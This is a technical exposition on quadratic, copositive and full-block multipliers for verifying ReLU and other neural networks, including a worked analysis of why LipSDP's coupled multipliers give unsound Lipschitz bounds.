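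The proof needs complementarity, w_i s_i = 0, as well as the product constraints. The diagonal entries of a doubly hyperdominant matrix D are never negative, so the weight −D_ii that wᵀDu puts on w_i s_i is never positive. The product constraints alone allow only positive weights there, but complementarity also allows negative ones. When Ebihara and colleagues introduced copositive multipliers for recurrent networks, they defined them without a free diagonal and used them alongside Zames–Falb multipliers. In their later paper on local Lipschitz constants, they include the free diagonal and show that the merged class contains the Zames–Falb multipliers and those that DeepSDP uses for ReLU.

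In this form, the earlier pair inequality for ReLU reduces to w_1 s_2 + w_2 s_1 ≥ 0, and the three-neuron cycle inequality reduces to w_1 s_2 + w_2 s_3 + w_3 s_1 ≥ 0. Every term is non-negative, so neither inequality needs the rearrangement argument, and the solver can weight each term separately.

The split of M never uses its row and column sums, which is why a ReLU network can do without those conditions, as the previous section found. Consider

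M = [[1, −2], [−2, 1]].

Both row sums of M are −1, so M is not doubly hyperdominant. The function φ(v) = v/2 is slope-restricted on [0,1] and passes through the origin, but it violates the constraint at v = (2, 2), where w and u both equal (1, 1) and wᵀMu is the sum of M's four entries, −2. For ReLU, the same form equals 2w_1 s_2 + 2w_2 s_1 at every input, which is never negative. It is 0 at v = (2, 2), where s = (0, 0), and 6 at v = (3, −1).

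DeepSDP's ReLU multipliers already include M. They have the form Λ + T, where Λ is a free diagonal matrix, and setting Λ = −I and T to the pair matrix with weight 2 gives M. In general, Λ + T can be any symmetric matrix with nonpositive off-diagonal entries, so DeepSDP has no row-sum condition to drop. However, it lacks the products w_i w_j and s_i s_j, and it has to give w_i s_j and w_j s_i the same weight. The missing products can loosen the certified bound. For the network φ(−φ(x)), DeepSDP's constraints certify R/2 unless the analyst also supplies interval bounds for the neurons.

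Scaling a ReLU's input by β ≥ 0 also scales its output by β, so in any valid constraint the analyst may replace (v_i, w_i) by (β_i v_i, β_i w_i), with a separate factor for each neuron. This enlarges the doubly hyperdominant class. For example, β = (1, 2) turns the pair matrix [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] into [[1, −2], [−2, 4]], which has a negative row sum and so lies outside the class. Once the products are included, however, scaling adds no new constraints. Vahedi Noori and colleagues point out that it turns every multiplier of the merged class into another member of the same class, because multiplying the weights by non-negative numbers does not reverse their signs.

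The additional freedom can determine whether a proof succeeds. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, tested a feedback loop with two state variables and five ReLUs. The matrix inequality for stability had no solution with doubly hyperdominant multipliers. With the products and the free diagonal, it had a solution, which proves that the loop is stable. The comparison introduced both at once, so it does not show which was decisive.

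### Copositive multipliers and the constant 1

The product constraint is a quadratic form in the vector (s, w), whose 2n entries are all non-negative:

(s, w)ᵀQ(s, w) ≥ 0.

Non-negative entries in Q are sufficient for this, but the inequality holds for every copositive Q, meaning one whose quadratic form is non-negative on all vectors with non-negative entries. For example, Q = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] has negative entries but is copositive because its quadratic form is a square. Ebihara and colleagues used copositive matrices because the conditions w ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0 are linear, while the existing multipliers were quadratic and relied on positive semidefinite matrices. Requiring Q to be positive semidefinite makes no use of these sign conditions, because the quadratic form must then be non-negative on all vectors.

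A form in (s, w) alone cannot tell ReLU from the function min(0, v). The graph of min(0, v) is the graph of ReLU turned through 180 degrees, and a quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and at (−v, −w). As Vahedi Noori and colleagues note, any purely quadratic constraint that holds for one of the two functions also holds for the other. For output bounds, Ebihara and colleagues therefore put a constant 1 in front and take Q copositive of order 2n + 1:

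(1, s, w)ᵀQ(1, s, w) ≥ 0.

The entries of Q in the constant's row are weights on 1·s_i and 1·w_i, which correspond to the linear conditions s_i ≥ 0 and w_i ≥ 0. The condition w_i ≥ 0 excludes min(0, v). The constant also lets the quadratic form include the biases in the neuron inputs v = W₀x + b₀. With biases, a product such as s_i s_j has constant and linear terms in x, which a quadratic form in (1, x, w) can represent. In the running example f(x) = φ(x + 1) − φ(x), the bias of the first neuron enters the matrix this way.

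### The tractable relaxation

Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. A single non-negative vector with a negative value proves that a matrix is not copositive, but nobody knows an efficient method that confirms copositivity for every matrix that has it. The usual substitute is to require

Q = S + N,

with S positive semidefinite and N free of negative entries. Any such sum is copositive, and a semidefinite program can search over S and N. For matrices of order up to 4, every copositive matrix has this form. Without the constant 1, the order is 2n, so the relaxation is exact for one or two neurons. With the constant, the order is 2n + 1, and exactness ends after a single neuron.

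From order 5 onward, the relaxation misses some valid constraints. The standard example is Horn's matrix H. Arrange five numbers in a circle, put 1 on the diagonal of H, −1 between neighbours and 1 between the others. Its quadratic form can be written in two ways:

(x_1 − x_2 + x_3 + x_4 − x_5)² + 4x_2x_4 + 4x_3(x_5 − x_4),

(x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4 + x_5)² + 4x_2x_5 + 4x_1(x_4 − x_5).

When all the x_i are non-negative, the upper expression is non-negative if x_5 ≥ x_4, and the lower one is non-negative if x_4 ≥ x_5. So H is copositive, and the outputs of any five ReLUs satisfy wᵀHw ≥ 0. The matrix X with 1 on the diagonal, 0.6 between neighbours and 0 elsewhere shows that H is not of the form S + N. X is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries, so if we multiply it entry by entry with any S or any N and add up the results, we get a non-negative number. With H, the sum is 5 − 10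 × 0.6 = −1.

Ebihara and colleagues mention sequences of increasingly large semidefinite programs, due to Lasserre and to de Klerk and Pasechnik, that approximate the set of copositive matrices to any desired accuracy. The programs grow too quickly to be practical for networks of realistic size.

### The semidefinite part does no work

If the analyst adds the multiplier to the certificate, as in all the proofs so far, S cannot improve the bound. For an output bound, the solver needs

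(c·f − d) + (input terms) + (complementarity terms) + (1, s, w)ᵀ(S + N)(1, s, w) ≤ 0

for all real x and w, with s written as w − v. The contribution of S is non-negative at every such point, whether or not the network can produce it. Removing S can therefore only lower the left side, and the inequality still holds with the same d. Any bound that the solver can certify with S and N, it can also certify with N alone.

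This removes a semidefinite constraint from the problem at no loss. Vahedi Noori and colleagues keep S in their program for feedback loops, where it adds a semidefinite condition on a matrix of order 2n. The multiplier enters their stability condition in the same additive way, so their program would return the same bound without S. Ebihara and colleagues and Nishinaka and colleagues use only entrywise non-negative matrices, since the copositive ones are intractable. This choice is no more conservative than using S + N, but it can be more conservative than using the full copositive class, which includes matrices such as Horn's that cannot be written as S + N.

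The same reasoning makes some entries of N unnecessary. Weights on the squares w_i² and s_i² and on the constant term add a term that is non-negative everywhere, so the solver can set them to zero. For two neurons, four useful products remain: w_1w_2, s_1s_2, w_1s_2 and w_2s_1. This argument applies only where S is an added term, so it does not cover the complete set of constraints for ReLU, in which semidefinite matrices appear in separate conditions for each sign pattern of v.

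The dual problem also shows what the remaining terms do. For a feedback loop, Nishinaka and colleagues derive a dual condition on a positive semidefinite matrix H̃ (they write H), which takes the place of the averages in the two-point test above. The product constraints require the average of every product to be non-negative, and complementarity requires the average of each w_i s_i to be zero. If H̃ has rank one, there is effectively only one point. All products of its entries w_i and s_j are then non-negative, so these entries have the same sign, and the point, negated if necessary, satisfies the three ReLU relations exactly. From this H̃ they obtain an initial state from which the loop does not settle to zero, so the certificate's failure reflects the loop's true behaviour. If the rank is higher, the points may be as artificial as (−R, −R, R) was for φ(−φ(x)), so the failure does not prove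 anything about the loop.

### Leaky ReLU

A leaky ReLU returns v for positive inputs and αv for negative ones, with α between 0 and 1. Its outputs can be negative, so w_i w_j ≥ 0 is unsound. With α = 0.1 and v = (1, −1), the outputs are 1 and −0.1 and their product is −0.1. The leaky ReLU is, however, a combination of its input and an ordinary ReLU, namely αv + (1 − α)max(0, v). Solving for the ReLU gives

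w_i − αv_i = (1 − α)max(0, v_i),  w_i − v_i = (1 − α)max(0, −v_i).

Both quantities are non-negative and their product is zero, so all the constraints of this section carry over if w_i − αv_i replaces w_i and s_i is unchanged. The product that failed becomes (w_1 − αv_1)(w_2 − αv_2), which is 0.9 × 0 = 0 at the point above. Complementarity becomes (w_i − αv_i)(w_i − v_i) = 0, again with a weight of either sign. The copositive class and its relaxation need no further change. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove the general statement for affine changes of variables and apply it to every function with one slope below zero and a different slope above. The products depend only on the signs of the two quantities, so each neuron can have its own α.

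### Tanh and other smooth activations

No such change of variables exists for tanh, because its graph is curved. Complementarity confines a graph to two straight lines, and an invertible affine map takes straight lines to straight lines. The original constraints also fail for tanh. At v = 1, tanh gives w = 0.76 and w(v − w) = 0.18, so a negative diagonal weight is unsound. At v = (1, −1), the product w_1w_2 is −0.58 and s_1s_2 is −0.06, and at v = (1, 1) the product w_1s_2 is −0.18.

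For tanh, the row and column conditions therefore remain necessary, in the doubly dominant form that only odd functions allow. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2018) makes the same distinction for filters over time, where the non-central coefficients may be positive only if the nonlinearity is odd.

Multiplying non-negative quantities also gives valid constraints for activations other than ReLU, though weaker ones. The outputs of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so (1 − w_i)(1 + w_j) ≥ 0 is a valid coupling constraint once the vector contains the constant 1. Softplus, the smooth function log(1 + eᵛ), is closer to ReLU. It satisfies w > 0 and w > v, so all the ReLU product constraints remain valid, but w_i s_i is positive rather than zero, so the diagonal multipliers are no longer free in sign.

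The description of tanh can also be tightened by fitting it to the range of inputs that a neuron can actually receive. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) fits quadratic inequalities to sample points on and off the graph, then verifies each inequality over the whole range using a polynomial approximation of tanh with a known error. Each inequality concerns a single neuron, so the inequalities narrow the set of possible pairs (v_i, w_i) without coupling neurons. For ReLU, the three relations already describe each neuron exactly, so the paper reduces the remaining looseness by coupling ReLUs within blocks of neurons and by tightening the bounds on their inputs and outputs.

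## Full-block multipliers and the complete set for ReLU

Each constraint so far came from a known fact about the neurons, such as a shared slope bound or a sign. The full-block approach instead starts with a multiplier M whose blocks can all be dense, and the aim is to find a condition on M under which zᵀMz ≥ 0 holds for all neurons of a given kind. For ReLU, a finite list of conditions on M describes every quadratic constraint in (v, w) that n ReLUs satisfy.

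### A condition over a box

If φ is slope-restricted on [0,1] and φ(0) = 0, each output w_i lies between 0 and v_i, so w_i = θ_i v_i for some θ_i in [0,1]. Control theorists call this a sector bound. It is weaker than slope restriction because it compares each point of the graph only with the origin. With the factors θ_i on the diagonal of a matrix Θ, the whole layer satisfies w = Θv. Then

zᵀMz = vᵀM_Θ v, where M_Θ = [I; Θ]ᵀM[I; Θ]

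and [I; Θ] is the identity matrix stacked on Θ. If M has blocks X and Y in its upper row and Yᵀ and Z in its lower row, then M_Θ = X + YΘ + ΘYᵀ + ΘZΘ.

The factors θ_i change with the input and are known only to lie in [0,1], so Θ lies in the box of diagonal matrices with entries in that interval. M is a full-block multiplier if M_Θ is positive semidefinite (M_Θ ⪰ 0) for every Θ in this box. The quadratic constraint then holds for all sector-bounded neurons. The converse also holds, because if vᵀM_Θ v is negative for some v and some Θ in the box, the linear functions φ_i(t) = θ_i t satisfy the sector bound but violate the constraint at v. The condition therefore describes every quadratic constraint that follows from sector bounds alone.

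The diagonal multiplier passes, since it gives M_Θ = 2ΛΘ(I − Θ), a diagonal matrix without negative entries. A constraint with coupling that also passes is

(v_1 − v_2)² + 4w_1w_2 ≥ 0.

Here M_Θ has 1 in both diagonal positions and 2θ_1θ_2 − 1 off the diagonal. The off-diagonal entry lies between −1 and 1, so M_Θ is semidefinite. The averaging test shows that the constraint is new, using two points with v = (5, 5), one with w = (2, −1) and the other with w = (−1, 2). Each diagonal term w_i(v_i − w_i) sums to 0 over the two points, so no diagonal multiplier can exclude both, but the coupled expression is −8 at each.

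### From the box to its corners

The box contains infinitely many matrices Θ, too many for a semidefinite program to check. If no diagonal entry of Z is positive, it is enough to check M_Θ ⪰ 0 at the 2ⁿ corners, where every θ_i is 0 or 1. Fix v and all the factors except θ_i. Then vᵀM_Θ v is a quadratic in θ_i with leading coefficient Z_ii v_i². Since Z_ii ≤ 0, the quadratic is concave, so its minimum on [0,1] is at an endpoint. Moving each factor in turn to the endpoint with the smaller value never raises vᵀM_Θ v, and it ends at a corner. So if M_Θ ⪰ 0 at every corner, it holds on the whole box. Ebihara and colleagues use the test in this form.

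Without the sign condition, the corner test is unsound. For a single neuron, the quadratic form (v − 2w)² − v²/2 violates the condition because the lower-right entry of its matrix is 4. It equals v²/2 at both corners, w = 0 and w = v, but −v²/2 for the function φ(v) = v/2.

Biertümpfel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Exact, Finite Dimensional Representation for Full-Block, Circle Criterion Multipliers*, use a stricter version in which the whole block Z must be negative definite. This makes M_Θ jointly concave in all the factors, but it excludes the coupled constraint above, whose Z has eigenvalues 2 and −2. They also give an exact, finite description of the full-block set that needs no condition on Z but requires 4ⁿ matrices of order 2n to be copositive.

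For the sector [0,1], fewer conditions are enough. Under the sector bound, the output w_i and the removed part u_i = v_i − w_i never have opposite signs. For each sign pattern, written as a diagonal matrix D with entries ±1, the possible vectors are therefore w = Da and u = Db, with a and b non-negative. Substituting v = D(a + b) and w = Da turns zᵀMz into a quadratic form in (a, b), and M is valid exactly when this form is copositive for every D. Since D and −D give the same form, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions, which for three neurons means 4 instead of 64.

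In a numerical example, Biertümpfel and colleagues bounded the gain (the largest ratio of output signal size to input signal size) of a feedback loop with three sector-bounded functions. Diagonal multipliers gave a bound of 11.49, their corner test 7.844 and the copositive description 6.050, with computation times of 0.135, 0.163 and 0.336 seconds. The copositive bound is about 23 percent lower than the corner-test bound (the paper gives 12.87 percent, which does not match these figures). Some of this reduction may come from the stricter condition on Z. The full-block set could also give a bound below 6.050, because the copositive matrices here have order 6 and the usual relaxation is exact only up to order 4. The paper counts neurons rather than matrix order when it calls the relaxation exact.

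### Adding the shared activation

The full-block condition does not require the neurons to share φ, and Biertümpfel and colleagues prove that sharing it yields no extra constraints when only sector bounds are known. Suppose M fails for some mixture of sector-bounded functions at an input v. A slight change to v makes its entries distinct and nonzero, and M still fails. A single function can then pass through all the points (v_i, w_i) and the origin, with straight lines between neighbouring points, and stay within the sector. So M also fails for neurons that share this function. Neurons that share φ must have equal outputs when their inputs are equal, but without a slope bound, nearly equal inputs can have very different outputs. A quadratic form is continuous, so it cannot separate the two cases.

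Repetition becomes useful once the slope is also bounded, as in the doubly hyperdominant constraints. In 2017, Fetzer and Scherer added a full-block multiplier to a doubly hyperdominant one. The sum is sound for neurons that share a slope-restricted φ with φ(0) = 0, because both terms are then non-negative. *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (2021) combines the two classes in the same way for feedback loops, with Zames–Falb filters over time instead of static matrices.

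Ebihara and colleagues considered this sum the best tractable static multiplier for ReLU before their own copositive ones. On a recurrent network with six ReLUs and two adjustable weights, a and b, adding copositive multipliers to the sum enlarged the region of (a, b) in which they could prove stability. At (a, b) = (1.0, 1.4), a simpler test that used only the signs of the outputs proved stability, but the Fetzer–Scherer sum did not. Sector and slope bounds don't capture this sign information, since they also hold for functions with negative outputs.

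Even for slope-restricted functions in general, the sum does not contain every valid constraint. Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, gives an example for two neurons, found by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In the notation used here it reads

‖u‖² + ‖w‖² + (3/2)(w_1u_1 + w_2u_2) + 2w_1u_2 − 4w_2u_1 ≥ 0.

The constraint holds whenever the neurons share a slope-restricted φ with φ(0) = 0. If neuron 1 instead applies the zero function and neuron 2 is a ReLU, the input v = (1, 1) gives u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), and the left side is −2. The constraint therefore depends on the neurons sharing an activation. Kharitenko proves that it is not the sum of a semidefinite form and a doubly hyperdominant one.

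This extends to the Fetzer–Scherer sum. Suppose that subtracting 2wᵀNu, for a doubly hyperdominant matrix N, leaves a remainder that is non-negative for all sector-bounded neurons, that is, for all u and w with w_iu_i ≥ 0. At u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 2 + N_21), the remainder is 1 − (2 + N_21)², so N_21 must be at most −1. At u = (0, 1), take w_1 = N_12 − 1 and let w_2 be the larger of N_22 − 3/4 and 0. The remainder is then 1 − w_1² − w_2². Since N_12 ≤ 0, it is non-negative only if N_22 ≤ 3/4. The second row of N then has a negative sum, which contradicts double hyperdominance.

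Kharitenko also describes the complete set for neurons that share a monotone function, and the same description applies to slope restriction with u in place of the input. The n neurons and the origin can be sorted by value in (n + 1)! possible orders. For each order, the gaps between neighbouring values of w and of u give 2n numbers, which can take any non-negative values. M is valid exactly when zᵀMz, written in terms of these gaps, is copositive for every order. With four neurons, there are already 120 conditions.

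For a feedback loop with a single nonlinearity evaluated at six successive times, this set proved stability for slopes up to 2.1466. Doubly hyperdominant multipliers proved it up to 1.8315, and Zames–Falb filters of any length can prove it only up to about 1.8408. The loop can be unstable from a slope of 2.1471, so the full-block bound could be raised by at most about 0.0005.

### The complete set for ReLU

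Both descriptions above divide the possible points into pieces that non-negative numbers can parametrize. ReLU has a simpler division, because it is linear on every orthant, the set of inputs with a given pattern of signs. Let D be the diagonal matrix of signs, with entries ±1, and let Θ = (I + D)/2, which has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. If a is the vector of absolute values |v_i|, then v = Da and w = Θa. The quadratic form becomes

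zᵀMz = aᵀM_D a, where M_D = [D; Θ]ᵀM[D; Θ].

Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that M gives a valid constraint for n ReLUs if and only if all 2ⁿ matrices M_D are copositive.

Suppose first that every M_D is copositive. Any input v lies in some orthant, and its absolute values form a non-negative vector a, so aᵀM_D a ≥ 0 for the corresponding D and the constraint holds at v. Conversely, suppose M_D is not copositive for some D. Then some non-negative vector a has aᵀM_D a < 0. Set v = Da. Where D has a 1, v_i = a_i ≥ 0 and ReLU returns a_i. Where D has a −1, v_i = −a_i ≤ 0 and ReLU returns 0. The output is therefore Θa, and the constraint fails at this v.

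Since ΘD = Θ, we have M_D = D M_Θ D, so M_D is semidefinite exactly when M_Θ is. The corner test therefore requires M_D to be semidefinite, whereas the complete set requires it only to be copositive. The semidefinite condition is stronger because, at each corner Θ, it covers every v, including inputs whose signs would put the neurons in a different state. For example, when both neurons are active, the constraint w_1w_2 ≥ 0 has an M_D with 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere, which is copositive but not semidefinite, so the constraint fails the corner test. The complete set also drops the sign condition on Z, because a ReLU's factor θ_i is always 0 or 1, so the interior of the box does not matter. The constraint (v − 2w)² − v²/2 ≥ 0 is therefore sound for ReLU, although it is unsound for φ(v) = v/2.

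To bound outputs, the quadratic form must also include the constant 1. The same argument applies to the vector (1, a). Because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the sign of a quadratic form, M is valid exactly when 2ⁿ matrices of order n + 1 are copositive.

### Which functions satisfy every constraint

Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that the complete set of constraints for ReLU admits only one other function, the flipped ReLU, min(0, v), which no purely quadratic constraint can separate from ReLU. Complementarity with weights of both signs forces each w_i to be 0 or v_i. The products of different neurons' w_i and s_i = w_i − v_i then force all the nonzero w_i and s_i to have the same sign. If all the w_i and s_i are non-negative, w is the ReLU output, and if they are all non-positive, w is the flipped ReLU output.

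This argument applies to each input separately, so a function that returns the ReLU output at some inputs and the flipped output at others also satisfies every constraint. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption. Their proof assumes that each output depends only on its own neuron's input, which is enough for two or more neurons. Continuity would also be enough, because the two outputs differ everywhere except at v = 0, and a continuous function of two or more inputs cannot switch between them.

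### Why testing copositivity is hard

The theorem replaces infinitely many inputs with finitely many matrices, but each matrix poses a difficult problem. Murty and Kabadi showed in 1987 that deciding copositivity is co-NP-complete. A link to graphs explains why. Let A be the adjacency matrix of a graph, with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes, and let J be the matrix of all ones. The matrix

t(I + A) − J

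is copositive exactly when no set of mutually unconnected nodes has more than t members. One direction is easy to check. If k nodes are mutually unconnected, the vector with a 1 for each of them and 0 elsewhere gives the value tk − k², which is negative for k > t. A fast test for copositivity would therefore find the size of the largest such set, a standard NP-hard problem. Horn's matrix from the previous section is the case t = 2 for a ring of five nodes.

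The difficulty comes from testing copositivity, not from the number of sign patterns. Let M have a matrix Q in its lower-right block and zeros elsewhere, so that zᵀMz = wᵀQw. The outputs of n ReLUs can be any non-negative vector, so M is valid exactly when Q is copositive. Any exact test for ReLU multipliers therefore decides copositivity, so no such test can be efficient for all n unless P = NP.

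In practice, Vahedi Noori and colleagues replace the copositivity condition for each sign pattern with the usual relaxation. The matrices M_D have order n, so the relaxation is exact for up to four neurons.

### An experiment with four ReLUs

Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared the complete set with the product class of the previous section, which combines complementarity with copositive multipliers in (s, w). Their test system is a feedback loop with four states and four ReLUs, in which a parameter α scales the effect of the ReLUs on the rest of the loop. At α = 0 the loop is linear and has a gain of 39.8. They computed upper bounds on the gain for 20 values of α between 0 and 0.6, and the complete set gave the lower curve. Computing all 20 bounds took 17.5 seconds with the product class and 22.1 seconds with the complete set.

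The difference grows for larger α. The product class proves stability only for α below 0.699, while the complete set proves it up to about 1.1016. The paper takes this to indicate that the product class is strictly smaller than the complete set. However, the comparison used the relaxed product class, and the exact version is as powerful as the complete set in this test.

To see this, write v = w − s, so that zᵀMz becomes a quadratic form q(s, w), and let c(s, w) = Σ w_i s_i be the sum of the complementarity terms. Suppose zᵀMz is strictly positive at every nonzero point of the ReLU graph. Let K be the set of unit vectors (s, w) with non-negative entries, which is closed and bounded.

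- The points of K with c = 0 are exactly the ReLU points of length 1, so q is positive there. By continuity it is also positive in a neighbourhood of these points.
- On the rest of K, c is never zero, so it has a positive minimum δ, and q is at least −C for some positive number C.
- If ρ is larger than C/δ, then q + ρc is positive on all of K. Since a quadratic form scales, q + ρc is copositive.

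The complementarity weights may have either sign, so the analyst can subtract ρc again. M is then the sum of a copositive multiplier and a complementarity term, so it belongs to the exact product class.

If M belongs to the complete set but vanishes somewhere on the graph, M + εI is strictly positive there for every ε > 0 and so lies in the product class. The two exact classes can therefore differ only at the boundary. The stability condition is a strict matrix inequality, so if M satisfies it, M + εI does too for small enough ε. With exact copositivity, both classes would therefore prove stability for the same values of α and give the same bounds on the gain.

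The measured gap must therefore come from the relaxation. For four ReLUs, the product class requires one copositive matrix of order 8, and the relaxation excludes some copositive matrices of that order. The complete set requires sixteen copositive matrices of order 4, all of which the relaxation can represent. Biertümpfel and colleagues and Kharitenko both cite the theorem but do not discuss this point.

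A constraint on three ReLUs shows how the relaxation loses information. Arrange w_1, w_2, s_1, s_2 and w_3 in a circle, in this order, and take the quadratic form of Horn's matrix. On the ReLU graph it simplifies according to which of the first two neurons are active:

| Active among neurons 1 and 2 | Value of the form |
|---|---|
| Both | (w_1 − w_2 − w_3)² |
| Only neuron 1 | (w_3 − w_1 − s_2)² |
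| Only neuron 2 | (s_1 − w_2)² + w_3² + 2w_3(s_1 + w_2) |
| Neither | (s_2 − s_1 − w_3)² |

Every value is non-negative, so the constraint is valid. The complete set includes it even after relaxation, because the conditions have order 3. The exact product class also includes it because Horn's matrix is copositive.

The relaxed product class does not contain the Horn form. The previous section used a matrix X to show that the relaxation misses Horn's matrix, and here X serves as the averages in the averaging test. An entry of X is zero when its two numbers are not neighbours on the circle. Since w_1 is not a neighbour of s_1, and w_2 is not a neighbour of s_2, X also satisfies complementarity when s_3 is set to zero. No constraint in the relaxed product class can exclude X, but the Horn form assigns it −1.

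With one or two ReLUs, the relaxed product class is exact and no such gap can arise. With five or more, both relaxations are inexact, but Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that the relaxed complete set still contains the relaxed product class. A more accurate approximation of copositivity could also strengthen the product class without requiring a separate condition for each sign pattern.

### Householder and MaxMin activations

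Some activations, such as the Householder activation, need no copositive matrices. Networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant use this activation, which acts on a vector of inputs rather than on each input separately. Given an input vector v and a fixed unit vector h, it returns v if h·v ≥ 0 and the mirror image Rv otherwise, where R = I − 2hhᵀ. With two inputs and h = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps the inputs, so the activation, called MaxMin in this case, returns the larger input first and the smaller second.

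The activation can be written in terms of ReLU, but the change of variables is not invertible, so the complete set for ReLU does not simply carry over. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore derive the set directly. M is valid if and only if

[I; I]ᵀM[I; I] ⪰ 0 and [I; R]ᵀM[I; R] ⪰ 0.

For a single ReLU, each linear piece of the activation covers a half-space. For any v, either v or −v lies in that half-space, and a quadratic form has the same value at both. A form that is non-negative on the half-space is therefore non-negative everywhere, so it is positive semidefinite. This argument fails for two or more ReLUs because an orthant and its negative no longer fill the whole space.

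Two conditions are enough only for a single group of inputs. Practical layers apply the activation to many groups, and Vahedi Noori and colleagues conjecture that a similar construction covers them. That construction would need more than semidefinite conditions. With two MaxMin pairs, the outputs satisfy w_1 ≥ w_2 and w_3 ≥ w_4, so (w_1 − w_2)(w_3 − w_4) ≥ 0 is a valid constraint. But its matrix is indefinite on each linear piece, because the product changes sign when the inputs of only one pair are swapped. With several groups, as with several ReLUs, the signs of several differences matter at once, so copositivity conditions are needed again.

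## Why coupled multipliers fail for Lipschitz bounds

The coupling terms that LipSDP included in 2019 are unsound for differences between two evaluations. With them, the program can wrongly certify a Lipschitz constant of zero for a non-constant network.

### The coupled constraint in LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues carried the pair terms of DeepSDP over to differences. For slopes in [0,1], their Lemma 1 states that

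δwᵀT(δv − δw) ≥ 0, where T = Λ + Σ λ_ij (e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)ᵀ,

for every pair of evaluations and all non-negative weights. The weight λ_ij multiplies the expression

(δw_i − δw_j)((δv_i − δv_j) − (δw_i − δw_j)).

Fazlyab and colleagues present three versions of the method. LipSDP-Network uses all the weights in T, LipSDP-Neuron keeps only the diagonal matrix Λ, and LipSDP-Layer uses a single weight for each layer. They describe LipSDP-Network as the most accurate and the slowest.

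The proof first shows, correctly, that the constraint holds on one evaluation if all neurons apply the same slope-restricted function φ with φ(0) = 0. It then applies this result to the shifted functions that describe the differences, but these functions generally differ from neuron to neuron.

### A certificate for a false bound

In the running example f(x) = φ(x + 1) − φ(x), both neurons receive the input change δx, so δv_1 = δv_2 = δx, and the output changes by δw_1 − δw_2. With weight 1/2 on the pair term and no other weights, the left side of the LipSDP condition is

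−(δw_1 − δw_2)² + (δw_1 − δw_2)² − ρδx² = −ρδx².

This is never positive, even for ρ = 0, so the program returns a Lipschitz constant of 0. That bound is wrong, because it would make f constant, and f rises from 0 to 1.

The evaluations at x̂ = −1 and x = 0 show the error. From x̂ to x, the first neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and its output rises by 1, while the second neuron's input rises from −1 to 0 and its output stays at 0. So δv = (1, 1) and δw = (1, 0), and the pair expression equals 1 × (0 − 1) = −1, but under the lemma it should be non-negative.

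Diagonal weights give the right answer. For λ_1 = λ_2 = 1 and ρ = 1, the left side is

2δw_1(δx − δw_1) + 2δw_2(δx − δw_2) + (δw_1 − δw_2)² − δx² = −(δx − δw_1 − δw_2)².

This proves L ≤ 1, and the ramp has slope 1 between −1 and 0, so the bound is exact.

No change to the weights can fix the coupled version, as a second network shows. Let g(x) = φ(x) − φ(x), which is zero everywhere. It has the same weight matrices as f and differs only in a bias. Biases cancel in the LipSDP condition, so f and g give the same program and therefore the same bound. A bound of 0 would be correct for g, but the smallest correct bound for f is 1, so any sound method that ignores the biases must return at least 1 for both.

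Pauli and colleagues published the refutation in 2020 with a tanh network of the same kind:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The network was chosen because it resembles the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, with an error of at most 0.0843, so its Lipschitz constant must be close to 1 (maximizing the derivative gives about 0.93). Both neurons have input weight −1, and their output weights are −1 and 1, so the pair term again cancels the output term and the LipSDP condition holds for arbitrarily small ρ.

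They also tested the lemma on two ReLUs outside a network. With the inputs v = (0, 1) and v̂ = (−1.5, 0), the differences are δv = (1.5, 1) and δw = (0, 1). In matrix form, the constraint is twice the pair expression, so its value is 2 × (−1) × (0.5 + 1) = −3. The preprint gives −2, which is the value for v̂ = (−1, 0). Both values are negative, so the error does not affect the refutation.

### Why the experiments did not expose the error

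Fazlyab and colleagues report that the bounds from the fully coupled program almost coincide with the norm of the product of all weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The program can never return less than this norm, whether or not it is sound, so the close match doesn't show that it is sound and tight. This is because the identity function has slope 1 everywhere and makes δv − δw vanish, so it satisfies every coupled constraint, and with identity activations the network reduces to the product of its weight matrices. In the running example, this product is 1 − 1 = 0, and the coupled program returns exactly 0, although the true constant is 1.

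The product norm is not always a lower bound on an individual network's Lipschitz constant either. For the ReLU network h(x) = φ(x) − φ(−x), the product of the weights is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, but h(x) = x for every x, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. With both biases set to 1, the network becomes φ(x + 1) − φ(−x + 1), which has slope 2 near zero, where both neurons are active. A bound close to the product norm can thus lie below or above the true constant.

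Fazlyab and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) states that the full matrices were wrong and credits Pauli and colleagues with correcting them. In the same year, Xue and colleagues still presented LipSDP with a banded or dense T, although only a diagonal T is sound. More recent work usually restricts T to be diagonal. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), for example, explains that it does so to avoid the counterexamples.

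### Differences carry no trace of a shared activation

For ReLU we can describe exactly which pairs (δv, δw) occur. Slope restriction puts each δw_i between 0 and δv_i, so δw = Θδv for a diagonal matrix Θ with entries θ_i in [0,1]. Conversely, every such Θ occurs with every δv. If δv_i is positive, let neuron i move from

v̂_i = −(1 − θ_i)δv_i to v_i = θ_iδv_i.

The input changes by δv_i, and the output goes from 0 to θ_iδv_i. If δv_i is negative, we instead start the input at −θ_iδv_i and end it at (1 − θ_i)δv_i, and the output again changes by θ_iδv_i. We can make this choice separately for each neuron, so nothing links one θ_i to another.

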